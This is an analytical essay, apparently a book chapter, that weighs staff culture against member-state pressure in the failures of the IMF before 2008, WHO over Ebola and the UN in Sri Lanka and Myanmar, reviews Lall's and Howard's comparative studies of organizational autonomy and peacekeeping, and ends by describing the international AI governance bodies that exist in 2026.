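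Attribution can't fill the gap, because it establishes whose act something was, not how much difference the act made. Klabbers argues that attribution works better for states, which control their own soldiers, than for international organizations, which have none. He points out that if NATO authorizes force and Belgian soldiers then kill someone, the death required both NATO's authorization and Belgium's acceptance of it. At Srebrenica, the Council wrote the mandate, governments chose how many soldiers to send, UN commanders decided when to ask for aircraft, and Dutch officers helped settle the evacuation. The courts could award damages only for the last of these.

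## Failures in which the staff had more room to act

In Rwanda and at Srebrenica, UN officials depended on governments for troops, so it is hard to say what they would have achieved with different beliefs. The culture explanation is easier to test where officials only had to say something, which was nearly the case in three other failures. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the IMF did not warn its members about the dangers growing in the banks. In 2009, senior UN officials resisted publishing figures on civilian deaths in Sri Lanka. In 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) took months to declare an emergency over Ebola. Official inquiries studied all three failures, and none concluded that a great power had forced the staff to keep quiet.

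### The IMF before the financial crisis

The IMF's staff review the economies of its member states, usually once a year. They also publish two regular reports, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and markets. They can mention a risk in any of these without a vote by governments.

The crisis began in the United States, where lenders had given mortgages to people who could repay them only if house prices kept rising. Banks bundled these "subprime" loans into securities and sold them around the world. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), a study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that from 2004 until the crisis broke in mid-2007, the IMF gave no clear warning of this danger to the United States or anyone else. It worried instead that the dollar would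 collapse, but the dollar became a safe haven. It also praised light American regulation and advised other rich countries to follow the American and British approach.

The evaluators blamed this largely on "groupthink". Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that a crisis was unlikely in a rich country. This closely matches Barnett and Finnemore's idea of insulation. The departments also worked in isolation from one another. According to a companion study of the United States by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), the *Global Financial Stability Report* of spring 2006 discussed what would happen to subprime borrowers if the housing market cooled and interest rates rose. The IMF's review of the American economy, published shortly afterwards, did not analyse subprime mortgages as a risk.

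Even the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, could not get his colleagues to follow up a warning. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers that new financial products might make the system more dangerous, and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. The IMF put the speech on its website, but its later reports took no account of it. Most staff thought the danger remote, and some people told the evaluators that colleagues had resented Rajan for commenting on their area of work.

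The findings on political pressure are less clear. Lamdany and colleagues concluded that it was not a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". The governments of some large economies had pressed staff to tone down criticism, but the United States government had not. A former senior official insisted that "we missed what we missed because we missed it". Other staff said they could not be frank with the biggest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments", and they expected their managers to side with a government in any dispute. A few governments had asked the IMF to replace members of the teams that reviewed them, and staff throughout the organization knew about these requests.

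If staff had seen the danger and hidden it, they would probably have been gloomier in private than in public. The evaluators found that the IMF's confidential assessments largely matched its public ones. In July 2007 staff were still telling the Executive Board that global growth would remain strong. This test is imperfect because the United States has a director on the Board, so staff might have held back there too. But some member governments wanted a warning that the staff didn't give. Several of their directors had complained that the staff were too optimistic, and one said in spring 2005 that they were describing "the calm before the storm".

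The IMF's treatment of different countries gives some support to both explanations. The same unit covered Ireland and Britain, and warned that Irish banks were exposed to an overheated property market but did not discuss similar risks in Britain. An exercise to identify countries at risk of a crisis covered only emerging economies, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich governments that they were on the list. This looks like deference to powerful members. But staff were just as complacent about Iceland, a country of about 300,000 people whose banks had grown from roughly the size of its economy to almost ten times that. In 2007 they called its prospects "enviable". Nobody at the IMF had much reason to fear Iceland, so the staff probably believed what they wrote.

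The United States repeatedly refused an in-depth IMF assessment of its financial system between 2004 and 2007, which supports blaming member states, but the refusal probably made less difference than it seems. In their official reply (IMF, 2011), staff wrote that national supervisors also would not share data on the largest banks, which made it hard to tell whether the new securities were spreading risk or concentrating it. But the evaluators found that staff had ignored or misread much of the data they did have. In April 2008, without any additional access, the IMF estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion. Britain had agreed to a follow-up assessment in 2006, and the IMF called its banking system one of the strongest in the rich world.

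The staff also objected that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation", since most financial experts outside the IMF missed the crisis too. This objection is serious, because if nearly all economists shared the mistake, an IMF with different management and the same recruits might have made it as well, and the fault lay more in the culture of the economics profession than in that of the IMF. The silos and career incentives, however, were the IMF's own. Several senior staff told the evaluators that expressing strong contrary views could ruin a career, while nobody was penalized for being wrong along with everyone else.

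It is much less clear that a warning would have prevented the crisis. When the IMF published its $1 trillion estimate, senior officials in some rich countries called it alarmist. The IMF had also proposed talks among the main governments on financial risks, but too few of them were interested. Bureaucratic culture is a good explanation for why the IMF didn't warn of the crisis, but governments might well have ignored a warning.

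### The World Health Organization and Ebola

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that governments revised in 2005, allow WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general has to consult a committee of experts and consider the affected country's views, but doesn't need that country's consent or a vote by member states. Margaret Chan, who held the post in 2014, therefore had a power that no UN official had in Rwanda or Bosnia.

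| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Ebola begins to spread among people in Guinea |
| 24 March 2014 | WHO's emergency staff in Geneva hold an urgent call with its Africa office about 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths |
| 31 March | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) calls the outbreak unprecedented |
| 5 May | Chan declares an international emergency over polio |
| 21 June | MSF says Ebola is out of control |
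| 8 August | Chan declares an international emergency over Ebola, after about 1,000 deaths |

The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In July 2015 the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. According to Daily Maverick's summary, the reasons included WHO's technocratic culture, poor risk assessment, and concern about the economic effects on the affected countries. Officials were also afraid of getting it wrong, because critics had accused WHO of raising a needless alarm over H1N1 flu in 2009. The panel said the director-general and her staff had not shown the independence and courage the decision required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*, the panel also criticized the hope that "good diplomacy"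 would be enough to manage the crisis.

Chan's other decisions help narrow down the cause. In 2009 she declared an emergency over H1N1 within days of learning that the virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States, so WHO was not always slow or afraid of offending a great power. If its culture made it timid in 2014, that culture must have changed after the H1N1 declaration, plausibly because of the criticism over H1N1. But Chan also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, so she was still willing to declare emergencies in some cases. Governments had already committed to eradicating polio, and a declaration helped a campaign they supported, whereas staff expected the governments affected by Ebola to object.

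Internal WHO emails and memos from June 2014, which the Associated Press published in March 2015, are good evidence of this expectation. In one of them, officials advised Chan that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act and cooperate less with WHO. Those countries, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, are among WHO's poorest and least influential members. Their governments could obstruct WHO's staff on their territory, but they could not threaten its budget. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that attributes the delay to the wishes of great powers.

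Member states still share the blame, as Kamradt-Scott argues using principal-agent theory in Kamradt-Scott (2016), in *WHO’s to blame?*.

Member states had cut WHO's budget for outbreaks and emergencies by about half for 2014 and 2015, and many had never built the disease surveillance that the treaty required. Akst's *WHO Unfit for Public Health Emergency* reports that the panel agreed WHO was short of money. Budget cuts help to explain why WHO had too few people in the field, and perhaps why it misjudged the risk. They don't explain why Chan waited until August to convene the expert committee, since convening it would have cost very little.

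Governments also contributed to the delay. The panel found that many had imposed travel restrictions that WHO had not recommended, and that these damaged the economies of the affected countries. Officials who hesitated to declare an emergency for fear of this damage were right that governments would break the rules. The terms of delegation also made the decision harder, because the treaty let Chan declare an emergency but not issue a lesser alert. In its response to the panel, WHO said that a committee would consider an intermediate level of alert.

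An earlier declaration might have saved many lives, but it is hard to say how many. MSF had already issued public warnings, and governments did little until the autumn. In September, within six weeks of the declaration, the United States announced that it would send about 3,000 troops, and the Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace. But by then the virus had reached Nigeria and infected American aid workers, which may have alarmed governments more than anything WHO said. Harvard FXB Center's *World Health Organization and Emergency Health* (2016) suggests that the outbreak itself may not have been preventable, but treats its disastrous spread as a failure of surveillance.

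### The UN in Sri Lanka

In the first months of 2009, Sri Lanka's army trapped the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, and hundreds of thousands of civilians on a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. As many as 40,000 civilians may have died before the war ended in May. The UN had withdrawn its international staff from the area the previous September, after the government said it could not guarantee their safety, but UN officials in the capital kept count of the dead using local sources.

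UN staff could have published this count without anyone's permission, and on 12 March senior officials in New York discussed whether to do so. The UN blacked out the account of this meeting in its published review, but readers could recover the text by copying and pasting it. According to TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015), several department heads and the UN's senior official in Sri Lanka would not endorse the numbers, which they called "not verified", and questioned a plan by the UN's human rights office to release them. Navi Pillay, who headed that office, went ahead the next day, saying that more than 2,800 civilians might have been killed since 20 January.

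Caution about unverified figures is reasonable, but Pillay showed that an official could publish them with a suitable warning. Her decision also shows that UN officials did not all share the same culture. Her office existed to speak about abuses, whereas the officials who objected were mostly responsible for delivering aid or managing relations with governments.

Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, commissioned Petrie, a former UN official, to review the UN's conduct in Sri Lanka. The resulting *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel* (2012), as reposted by Sri Lanka Brief, found an "institutional culture of trade-offs". Staff thought that keeping quiet was the only way to get more aid to civilians. They told the Security Council more about humanitarian needs than about who was causing them, because they thought this would keep governments engaged. The New York Times' *Leaked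 Report on Sri Lanka Critical of U.N* (2012) quotes a draft that described "a sustained and institutionalized reluctance" among staff in Sri Lanka to stand up for the people they were supposed to help.

The officials did face pressure, though mainly from the Sri Lankan government, which controlled their visas and their access to the war zone. Hilton, in *This Sri Lanka massacre shows UN has not learned from its failures*, describes the staff as inexperienced, intimidated by the government and unsupported by New York. The Security Council gave them little help either. Its members discussed the war informally but never put it on their formal agenda, partly because China and Russia objected. Many governments also regarded the Tigers as terrorists and were content to see them lose. According to VOA, Petrie's review blamed the staff, the Security Council and the UN Human Rights Council, a separate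 body of 47 elected states.

Pillay's statement is a partial test of whether candour would have changed anything. No government intervened after she made it. In late May the Human Rights Council held a special session on Sri Lanka and ended up praising its government, as the campaign group UN Watch complains in *U.N. blacks out memo admitting Human Rights Council failure on Sri Lanka*. This suggests that the cautious officials had judged governments correctly. But governments heard very little about who was doing most of the killing. Pillay's was a single statement, made only two months before the war ended, and other senior officials had declined to support her office's figures.

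After the war, officials discussed whether the UN should investigate it. According to another blacked-out passage, reproduced in the blog One Island Two Nations' *The UN internal "Petrie" report into Sri Lanka* (2012), several of them cited the lack of support among member states and suggested that Sri Lanka investigate itself. They acknowledged, however, that its past inquiries had not led to genuine accountability. Yet Ban did not need governments to agree. The journalist Frances Harrison points out in *What If the UN Had Spoken Out on Sri Lanka?* that his own lawyers had told him he could set up an inquiry, but he was reluctant to do so without strong international backing.

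In 2010 he did appoint a panel of experts, which in 2011 found credible allegations of war crimes by both sides. In 2014 the Human Rights Council, which had praised the government five years earlier, voted for an international investigation. The Council's membership had changed, and the United States had lobbied hard for the vote, so the panel was not solely responsible for it. Still, officials who treated the governments' position in 2009 as fixed were wrong about the longer term. The shift came too late to help the people who died on the beaches, but it weakens the case for having stayed silent afterwards.

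### Did it happen again in Myanmar?

In 2013 the UN responded to Petrie's review with Human Rights up Front, a programme that told staff throughout the organization to treat preventing serious abuses as part of their job. If bad habits had been the main problem in Sri Lanka, and the programme had changed them, the UN should have done better in the next comparable crisis.

That crisis came in Myanmar in August 2017. After attacks by an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reviewed the UN's work in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018 at the request of Secretary-General Guterres.

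Rosenthal's 2019 report described a familiar dispute. Some officials favoured quiet diplomacy, which they hoped would protect the UN's development work and the country's transition from military rule. Others wanted to speak publicly about the treatment of the Rohingya. Nobody at headquarters settled the argument, so the UN followed both strategies at once and neither worked. Rosenthal called the failure systemic and did not single out any official. He also thought the Security Council bore some responsibility because it had given the Secretariat too little support.

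The pattern recurred despite a reform aimed directly at it. One explanation is that a culture can survive instructions to change. Another is that the programme didn't change the conditions that had produced the culture. The staff still needed the host government's permission to work, and they still couldn't count on a divided Security Council to back them if the government withdrew it. Rosenthal's findings fit both explanations.

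The UN's leaders were much more outspoken once the expulsions began. Guterres wrote to the Security Council within about a week, and in September the UN's human rights chief called the campaign "a textbook example of ethnic cleansing". The Council did not agree on a statement until November. China opposed a resolution, and the Council did not pass one. As in Rwanda after the end of April 1994, speaking out did not lead to a rescue. If the staff's caution did harm in Myanmar, it probably did so in the years before 2017, when outside pressure might still have improved the treatment of the Rohingya.

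### Habit, or a guess about governments?

The IMF's failure is the only one of the four that the staff's culture alone could have caused, without any thought of how governments would react. The IMF's economists shared a trust in financial markets, and they would probably have missed the crisis even if every member state had asked them to be candid. Some of that culture, however, came from the economics profession.

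In the other cases, the habits at fault were largely in how staff dealt with governments. WHO's officials expected the affected countries to take offence. The UN's officials in Sri Lanka and Myanmar expected to lose access, and those in New York expected no support from member states. Some IMF staff held back because they expected their managers to side with a government. The inquiries found that officials anticipated a refusal or a reprisal in all four cases, though this was probably a secondary cause of the IMF's failure.

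Some of these guesses were better than others. Officials were right that the Human Rights Council would not condemn Sri Lanka in 2009. IMF staff seem to have overestimated the danger of criticizing the United States, which had put little pressure on them. WHO's officials never found out in the spring of 2014 how the affected governments would respond to a declaration. The staff's caution may have changed little where they guessed right, but culture was more to blame where the guess was wrong or nobody checked it, because governments might have accepted what the staff were afraid to say.

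In three of the four cases, officials feared their host governments most, and none of these was a great power. People usually blame either the staff or the permanent members of the Security Council, which leaves out the host governments. As in Mali and South Sudan, a host government could obstruct officials without any special voting rights, because the officials depended on its consent.

The inquiries may also exaggerate the role of culture. The organizations set them up, and the investigators were bound to find more evidence about staff, because they could interview staff and read internal files far more easily than they could examine what presidents and foreign ministers had said in private. Even so, the evidence that the organizations' officials had choices is strong. Pillay published her figures, Rajan gave his speech, and Chan declared an emergency over polio in the same spring that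 she did not declare one over Ebola.

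## What comparisons across organizations show

The cases so far have all been failures, and a feature that many failed organizations share may be just as common among successful ones. Studying only cases chosen because they failed, known as selection on failures, weakens the argument for blaming either bureaucratic culture or member states. Governments, for example, may have been just as stingy with missions that went well.

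### What failures alone can't show

Suppose a researcher studies 20 failed missions and finds that 18 of them had a rule-bound staff. To tell whether rule-bound staffs are linked to failure, she would also need to know how common they were in the 80 successful missions, which she did not study. The table uses invented numbers to show three possibilities.

| Successes with a rule-bound staff | Failure rate with a rule-bound staff | Failure rate with other staff |
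|---|---|---|
| 72 of 80 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 24 of 80 | 18 of 42 (43%) | 2 of 58 (3%) |
| 80 of 80 | 18 of 98 (18%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Every row has the same 20 failures. In the first row, missions with rule-bound staff fail exactly as often as other missions. In the second they fail far more often, and in the third far less often, though only two missions in that row had other staff. The researcher can't tell which row applies until she looks at the successes.

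Even the second row would not prove that rules cause failure. Officials may write more rules for dangerous missions, which are more likely to fail anyway. If so, relaxing the rules would not help. To make a fair comparison, researchers would have to compare missions of similar difficulty.

Defenders of the culture explanation can reply that a single case is sometimes enough to reveal a mechanism, even without showing how common it is. The Secretariat's files on Rwanda, for example, show that officials held back a warning, though no government is known to have asked them to. Hafner-Burton, von Stein and Gartzke (2008), in *International Organizations Count*, accept that case studies can uncover possible mechanisms, but warn that even carefully chosen cases are a poor basis for generalizing.

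It seems fair for Barnett and Finnemore to use Rwanda to show that a belief in neutrality sometimes does harm. But anyone who wants to rid the UN of that belief also needs to know how often it has helped.

### Why do some organizations do well?

Gutner and Thompson made a related criticism of Barnett and Finnemore in 2010. They thought the theory that bureaucracies are prone to pathology did not go very far in explaining why some international organizations perform well and others do not. They also thought it played down the power and interests of states, and pointed out that some organizations hardly have a bureaucracy to blame. Thompson had helped to show that some regional economic organizations had no meaningful secretariat.

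In their article, Barnett and Finnemore name conditions that they think make failure more likely, such as a vague mission. But they do not measure these conditions across organizations or check whether organizations that meet them fail more often.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, compared international economic organizations from 1950 onwards. She classed about 52% as alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Another 10% were effectively dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open but achieved little. This supports Barnett and Finnemore's observation that governments often keep organizations that don't work.

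Gray found that organizations were more likely to be functioning if they could attract good staff and let those staff make policy. Recruits care partly about where a secretariat is located, and member states choose the location. States can also stop an organization more directly, in ways its staff can't prevent. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African countries, stopped holding meetings in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

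### Fifty-three organizations compared

Lall's 2017 study is the most ambitious test of whether staff or states do more harm. In it, he checks his prediction that organizations perform better when their staff can resist state interference.

Lall measured performance using ratings that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments published between 2008 and 2013. He combined the ratings, which covered areas such as results, cost control and management, into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 53 organizations.

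To measure actual autonomy, he surveyed the heads of all 53. He asked whether the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the governing body's agenda, and whether that body usually decided by majority vote or needed unanimity. He added two figures from the accounts: the share of contributions from sources other than governments, and the share of income the organization earned itself. Each of the six items was worth up to one point. He then built a second index from the same items, based on the organization's written rules instead of its actual practice.

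The table shows how much higher an organization's rating tended to be for each extra point of autonomy, after Lall allowed for its age, its number of staff and whether it had offices outside its home country. The true figure probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| | Difference in rating per point | Standard error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual autonomy** | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
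| **Formal autonomy** | 0.018 | 0.022 | −0.03 to 0.06 |

An organization with two more points of actual autonomy would therefore score about 0.22 higher, which is more than a fifth of the scale. Formal autonomy made no clear difference. When each government's ratings were analyzed separately, the pattern for actual autonomy held for four of the five. In the Danish ratings, which covered only 17 organizations, the relationship was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

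Formal and actual autonomy were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lall reports that this is not statistically significant, but by the usual test for 53 cases, so strong a correlation would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The written rules probably do matter a little, but they are a poor guide to how much autonomy an organization has in practice.

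Actual autonomy, age, size and field offices together account for about 22% of the variation in the ratings, so other causes may explain much of the rest.

### Two food agencies in Rome

After his statistical analysis, Lall compared two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both are based in Rome and have about 4,000 staff, nearly universal membership and a mandate to promote food security. Yet in the British and Australian ratings, the WFP ranked eighth of 50 organizations and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

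Formally, the staff of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) have wide freedom. But in practice, committees of government delegates draw up the FAO's programme and budget, and its governing bodies nearly always wait for consensus even though its constitution allows voting. In 1946, food-exporting countries blocked a staff plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. At the WFP, the staff write the plans, and the governing body approves most of them unchanged and votes on sensitive questions. During the Cold War, WFP officials won approval for projects in Cuba and Vietnam that the United States opposed, often because the Americans expected to lose a vote and let the project through.

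Lall attributes the difference between the WFP and the FAO partly to their allies. The WFP relies on about 1,250 charities to hand out its food, and some of them, including CARE and Save the Children, lobbied the US government to let the agency buy food closer to where people were hungry. By his count, more than half of the FAO's partnerships existed only in name.

Almost the same governments supervise the FAO and the WFP, so the selfishness of states can't by itself explain why the WFP does so much better, but the terms of delegation might. The people the WFP feeds are easy to count, while the FAO mostly collects data, gives advice and drafts voluntary codes, and the effect of this work on hunger is very hard to measure. The difference in tasks also weakens Lall's comparison of their administrative spending. Administration has taken about a fifth of the FAO's spending and 7% of the WFP's,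 but an organization that buys and ships millions of tons of food will spend a small share on administration even if its offices are no better run.

Some evidence here also supports the cultural explanation. Lall mentions that the FAO had a bad reputation as a partner because others found it territorial. If its officials' habits put off allies who might have protected them from governments, the staff helped bring about the interference.

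Lall's book *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) extends the study to 54 organizations and to ratings published up to 2018, and adds ratings from a network of 18 donor countries. Of the three food agencies in Rome, the International Fund for Agricultural Development came 9th, the WFP 11th and the FAO 44th. Lall also compares four global health bodies and argues that actual autonomy, more than formal autonomy, explains their different results too.

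### Whose ratings are they?

The ratings come from governments that fund the organizations, and others may judge the same work differently. Khadka and Gelot (2026), in *Legitimacy in Peacekeeping*, found that civilians' support for a peacekeeping mission depended on how the peacekeepers behaved rather than on the mission's results, a very different standard from the one a donor's auditors use.

Lall replies that the five governments' ratings mostly agreed with one another and with surveys of people in developing countries. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings share sources. His book lists the British evaluation among the main sources for the Danish and Dutch ones, and most of the governments gave some weight to the same surveys.

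Independent secretariats may have scored well because rich donors prefer organizations in which poor countries can't outvote them. The World Bank came top in the 2023 ranking, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development was near the top. Both give more votes to countries that contribute more money. UNESCO and the International Labour Organization were near the bottom. A bias towards organizations that donors control can't explain the high scores, because it would lower the ratings of independent secretariats. Some of the link between autonomy and high ratings may also reflect a difference between banks and other bodies, because development banks earn interest on their loans, which Lall's index counts as autonomy. However, Lall's results held when he allowed for the five most common fields of work and for inequality of power among members.

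*Making global public policy work* reports a survey of experts instead of donor ratings. It covers organizations in seven fields, including security, and also concludes that performance often depends more on the authority an organization has in practice than on its formal authority. The survey is useful support, though experts may know an organization mainly by its reputation.

Lall's data have a serious gap on security. More than three-quarters of the 53 organizations worked on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. The 2023 list includes the UN's mine-clearing service and its Peacebuilding Fund, but no peacekeeping mission. A food agency that loses one government's support can look for money elsewhere, but a peacekeeping mission depends on governments for its troops. More independence from the Security Council would not have given Dallaire another infantry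 battalion.

### Does autonomy cause good performance?

Governments may leave an organization alone because it already works well. The timing of Lall's survey doesn't rule this out, because the organizations' heads answered it between September 2013 and January 2015, after the governments had published their ratings.

Governments may give more autonomy to organizations that already perform well. Lall tried to account for this by using only the part of autonomy that he could predict from how technical an organization's work was. This part should not depend on past performance, because governments don't make work more technical as a reward for good results. It was still associated with better performance. But the method assumes that technical work affects performance only by keeping governments out, and one of Lall's measures of technical work was the share of senior managers with a graduate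 qualification in their field. Well-qualified managers would probably run an organization better however much governments interfered. Lall acknowledges that he can't verify the assumption and advises caution.

In the book he treats the influence as running both ways, with good results attracting allies who protect autonomy, and autonomy improving results. This is plausible, but it makes the size of each effect harder to estimate. It also means that giving a badly run organization more autonomy might not start the cycle.

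### What Lall's results mean for the culture explanation

Lall presents his results as evidence against Barnett and Finnemore, but they never claimed that autonomy makes performance worse on average. The results do count against the cruder view that international officials generally need tighter control.

Testing Barnett and Finnemore's theory would require a measure of culture. Lall asked who drafts the budget, but not whether staff could report bad news or how many of them came from one profession. If autonomy increases the effect of culture on performance, for better or worse, then autonomous organizations should vary more in performance than closely controlled ones, even if they perform better on average. Researchers could test this prediction with data like Lall's.

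According to a review of *Making International Institutions Work* (2024), organizations with similar levels of actual autonomy can perform very differently. The review suggests that bureaucracies differ in their ambitions and working habits, and raises the question of why some defend their independence while others seem resigned to losing it. Culture is an obvious possible explanation for these differences, but so are money, leadership and the difficulty of the task.

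"Autonomy" also has several meanings. Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public policies?*, distinguish a secretariat's autonomy of will, roughly its ability to form its own position, from its autonomy of action, its ability to act on that position. They found that secretariats with little autonomy of will had little influence on policy, while autonomy of action was largely irrelevant. Autonomy of will is closer to what Barnett and Finnemore study, because a secretariat's beliefs matter more if it can form its own views. But an influential secretariat doesn't necessarily perform well, since it can persuade governments to adopt a bad policy.

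Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*, look for autonomy in an organization's committees rather than its secretariat. In Lall's account of the FAO, states use committees of government delegates to take control from the staff. Both claims can be true if a committee makes the organization more independent of individual governments without making its staff more independent.

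### Ten peacekeeping missions

The political scientist Lise Morjé Howard made the comparison that Lall's data can't provide. In the introduction to *UN Peacekeeping in Civil Wars* (Howard 2007), she complains that most scholars, and the UN's own "lessons learned" reports, had concentrated on the disasters. She thinks we should expect failure when outsiders enter a civil war, and that the puzzle is why the UN sometimes succeeds.

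She compared the ten most complex civil-war missions that the UN had completed by 2005. Six largely carried out their mandates. The table gives some of her judgments. The "peacekeeping rules" are consent, impartiality and limited force. "Learned" means the mission adapted to local conditions as it went along.

| Mission | How easy it looked beforehand (10 = easiest) | Followed peacekeeping rules | Learned | Outcome |
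|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 6 | Yes | Yes | Success |
| El Salvador | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Cambodia | 4 | Yes | Yes | Mixed success |
| Mozambique | 7 | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Eastern Slavonia (Croatia) | 8.5 | No | Yes | Success |
| East Timor | 5 | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Angola | 6.5 | Yes | Some | Failure |
| Somalia | 3.5 | No | No | Failure |
| Bosnia | 3.5 | No | No | Failure |
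| Rwanda | 6.5 | Yes | No | Failure |

These missions show the danger of studying only failures. Seven of the ten followed the peacekeeping rules, and five of those seven succeeded, so the UN's usual principles were clearly compatible with success. Only one of the other three succeeded. A historian who looked only at Rwanda might conclude that impartiality and limited force lead to disaster. Howard scores the three rules together, so the table can't isolate the effect of impartiality, and ten cases are too few for a statistical test.

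Difficulty explains some of the pattern. The successes average 6.3 on Howard's scale and the failures 5.0. But Rwanda looked easier beforehand than Namibia, Cambodia or East Timor, and some of the people she interviewed thought the great powers had given it few resources for that reason.

Howard concludes that a mission succeeds if and only if three conditions hold. The warring parties must consent to it. The powerful members of the Security Council must agree, and must take only a moderate interest. And the mission must learn in the field, guided more by local people than by headquarters.

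The second condition is surprising because people usually blame governments for caring too little. The Council's interest was high in Somalia and Bosnia, where the missions failed. *The ongoing multidimensional peacekeeping operations*, a later chapter of the same book, reports that missions tend to do worse when the great powers are heavily involved and better when headquarters lets people in the field make decisions. This fits Lall's argument about interference. However, great powers may also get more involved when a mission is already in trouble, so their involvement could be partly a result of the failure.

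The same UN department managed the missions in Rwanda and Mozambique at the same time, so a culture common to the whole department can't by itself explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. But that culture could have mattered in combination with local conditions. Impartiality works when both sides want peace, and can be disastrous when one of them is planning a genocide. Staff who learn from a mission as it unfolds would notice the difference. Howard's finding about learning therefore supports a version of the culture explanation in which missions fail because staff don't adapt, which is close to what Barnett and Finnemore call bureaucratic universalism.

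Learning matches the outcomes perfectly in her evidence for this, but she judged it knowing how each mission had ended, and it is easy to see learning in a success and rigidity in a failure. A mission that is going well also has more time and goodwill to help it adapt. In her *Conclusion*, Howard says the argument also holds for eight newer missions, including those in Liberia and Sierra Leone. These cases strengthen her evidence because she had not built the theory from them, though they were still under way and some could still have failed.

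### The statistical record of peacekeeping

Howard has since found that about two-thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War fulfilled their mandates, according to UN News' *Does UN Peacekeeping work?* (2022). Fulfilling a mandate is a modest standard, because the Security Council can set a mission an easy task, and a mission can complete its task while the war goes on.

Other researchers have compared wars with and without peacekeepers. Campbell and Cunningham reviewed this work and report that peacekeeping shortens wars, makes peace agreements last longer, reduces deaths among soldiers and civilians, and makes fighting less likely to spread. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reach a similarly favourable conclusion in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, while acknowledging well-known problems with missions.

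These comparisons have to allow for where peacekeepers go. The UN often sends missions to the hardest wars, so a simple comparison could make peacekeeping look useless even when it works. It could also overstate peacekeeping's success if governments supply troops more readily where they expect missions to succeed.

The results provide more evidence about governments than about staff. *Being Present Where It Counts* (2025), a study by the International Peace Institute, a think tank, cites consistent evidence that the presence of troops is a key reason missions reduce violence against civilians. Governments supply the troops, so their refusals probably lead to more deaths on average, and not only in Rwanda and Bosnia. Much less is known about how much the conduct of officials matters. Walter and colleagues call for research on which practices, mandates and mixes of personnel are effective,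 and a test of the culture explanation would need that kind of evidence.

Recent cuts may provide some of it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Peacekeeping in peril amid plummeting troop numbers and geopolitical deadlock* (2026) that the number of people serving in peace operations worldwide, by the UN and other bodies, fell at the end of 2025 to its lowest level in at least 25 years. The UN was still running 18 operations, as many as a year earlier (SIPRI 2026), so it had not simply closed missions it no longer needed.

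The UN made its cuts mainly because it was short of money. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* blames the two largest contributors, the United States and China, for not paying in full and on time. Less than three weeks into 2026, the shortfall had reached about $2.07 billion, or 39% of the peacekeeping budget. Security Council Report's *March 2026 Monthly Forecast* says that the cash crisis made missions less effective in 2025, and that the Council was divided over four of the eight peacekeeping mandates it renewed that year. If Howard is right that missions need the Council's agreement, those divisions could hurt them too.

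The money ran out for reasons that had little to do with conditions in the field, so researchers have an unusual chance to measure what troops achieve. If violence rises where peacekeepers have left and not in similar places where they have stayed, the cuts are probably responsible. Commanders will have tried to close the safest bases first, so a simple comparison may understate the harm. A harder but more revealing study would compare missions that lost similar shares of their troops. The Secretariat's staff can't replace the withdrawn soldiers, but they decide where to send the rest and how frankly to tell the Council about the effects of the cuts.

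## What the answer means for an international AI body

Governments have begun to create international bodies for AI, but no worldwide body can yet inspect a developer or order one to stop. The designers of a stronger body will have to decide how far to trust its staff and its member states, and the record of older organizations gives them reason to be wary of both.

### What exists at the end of 2026

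In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who review research on AI and report every year. Their three-year term began in February 2026, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the Panel published its first findings on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva.

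National institutes that test AI models work together in a network outside the UN. The United States convened it in November 2024, and its members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Each institute answers to its own government, so the network resembles a group of national agencies more than an organization with its own secretariat. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills.

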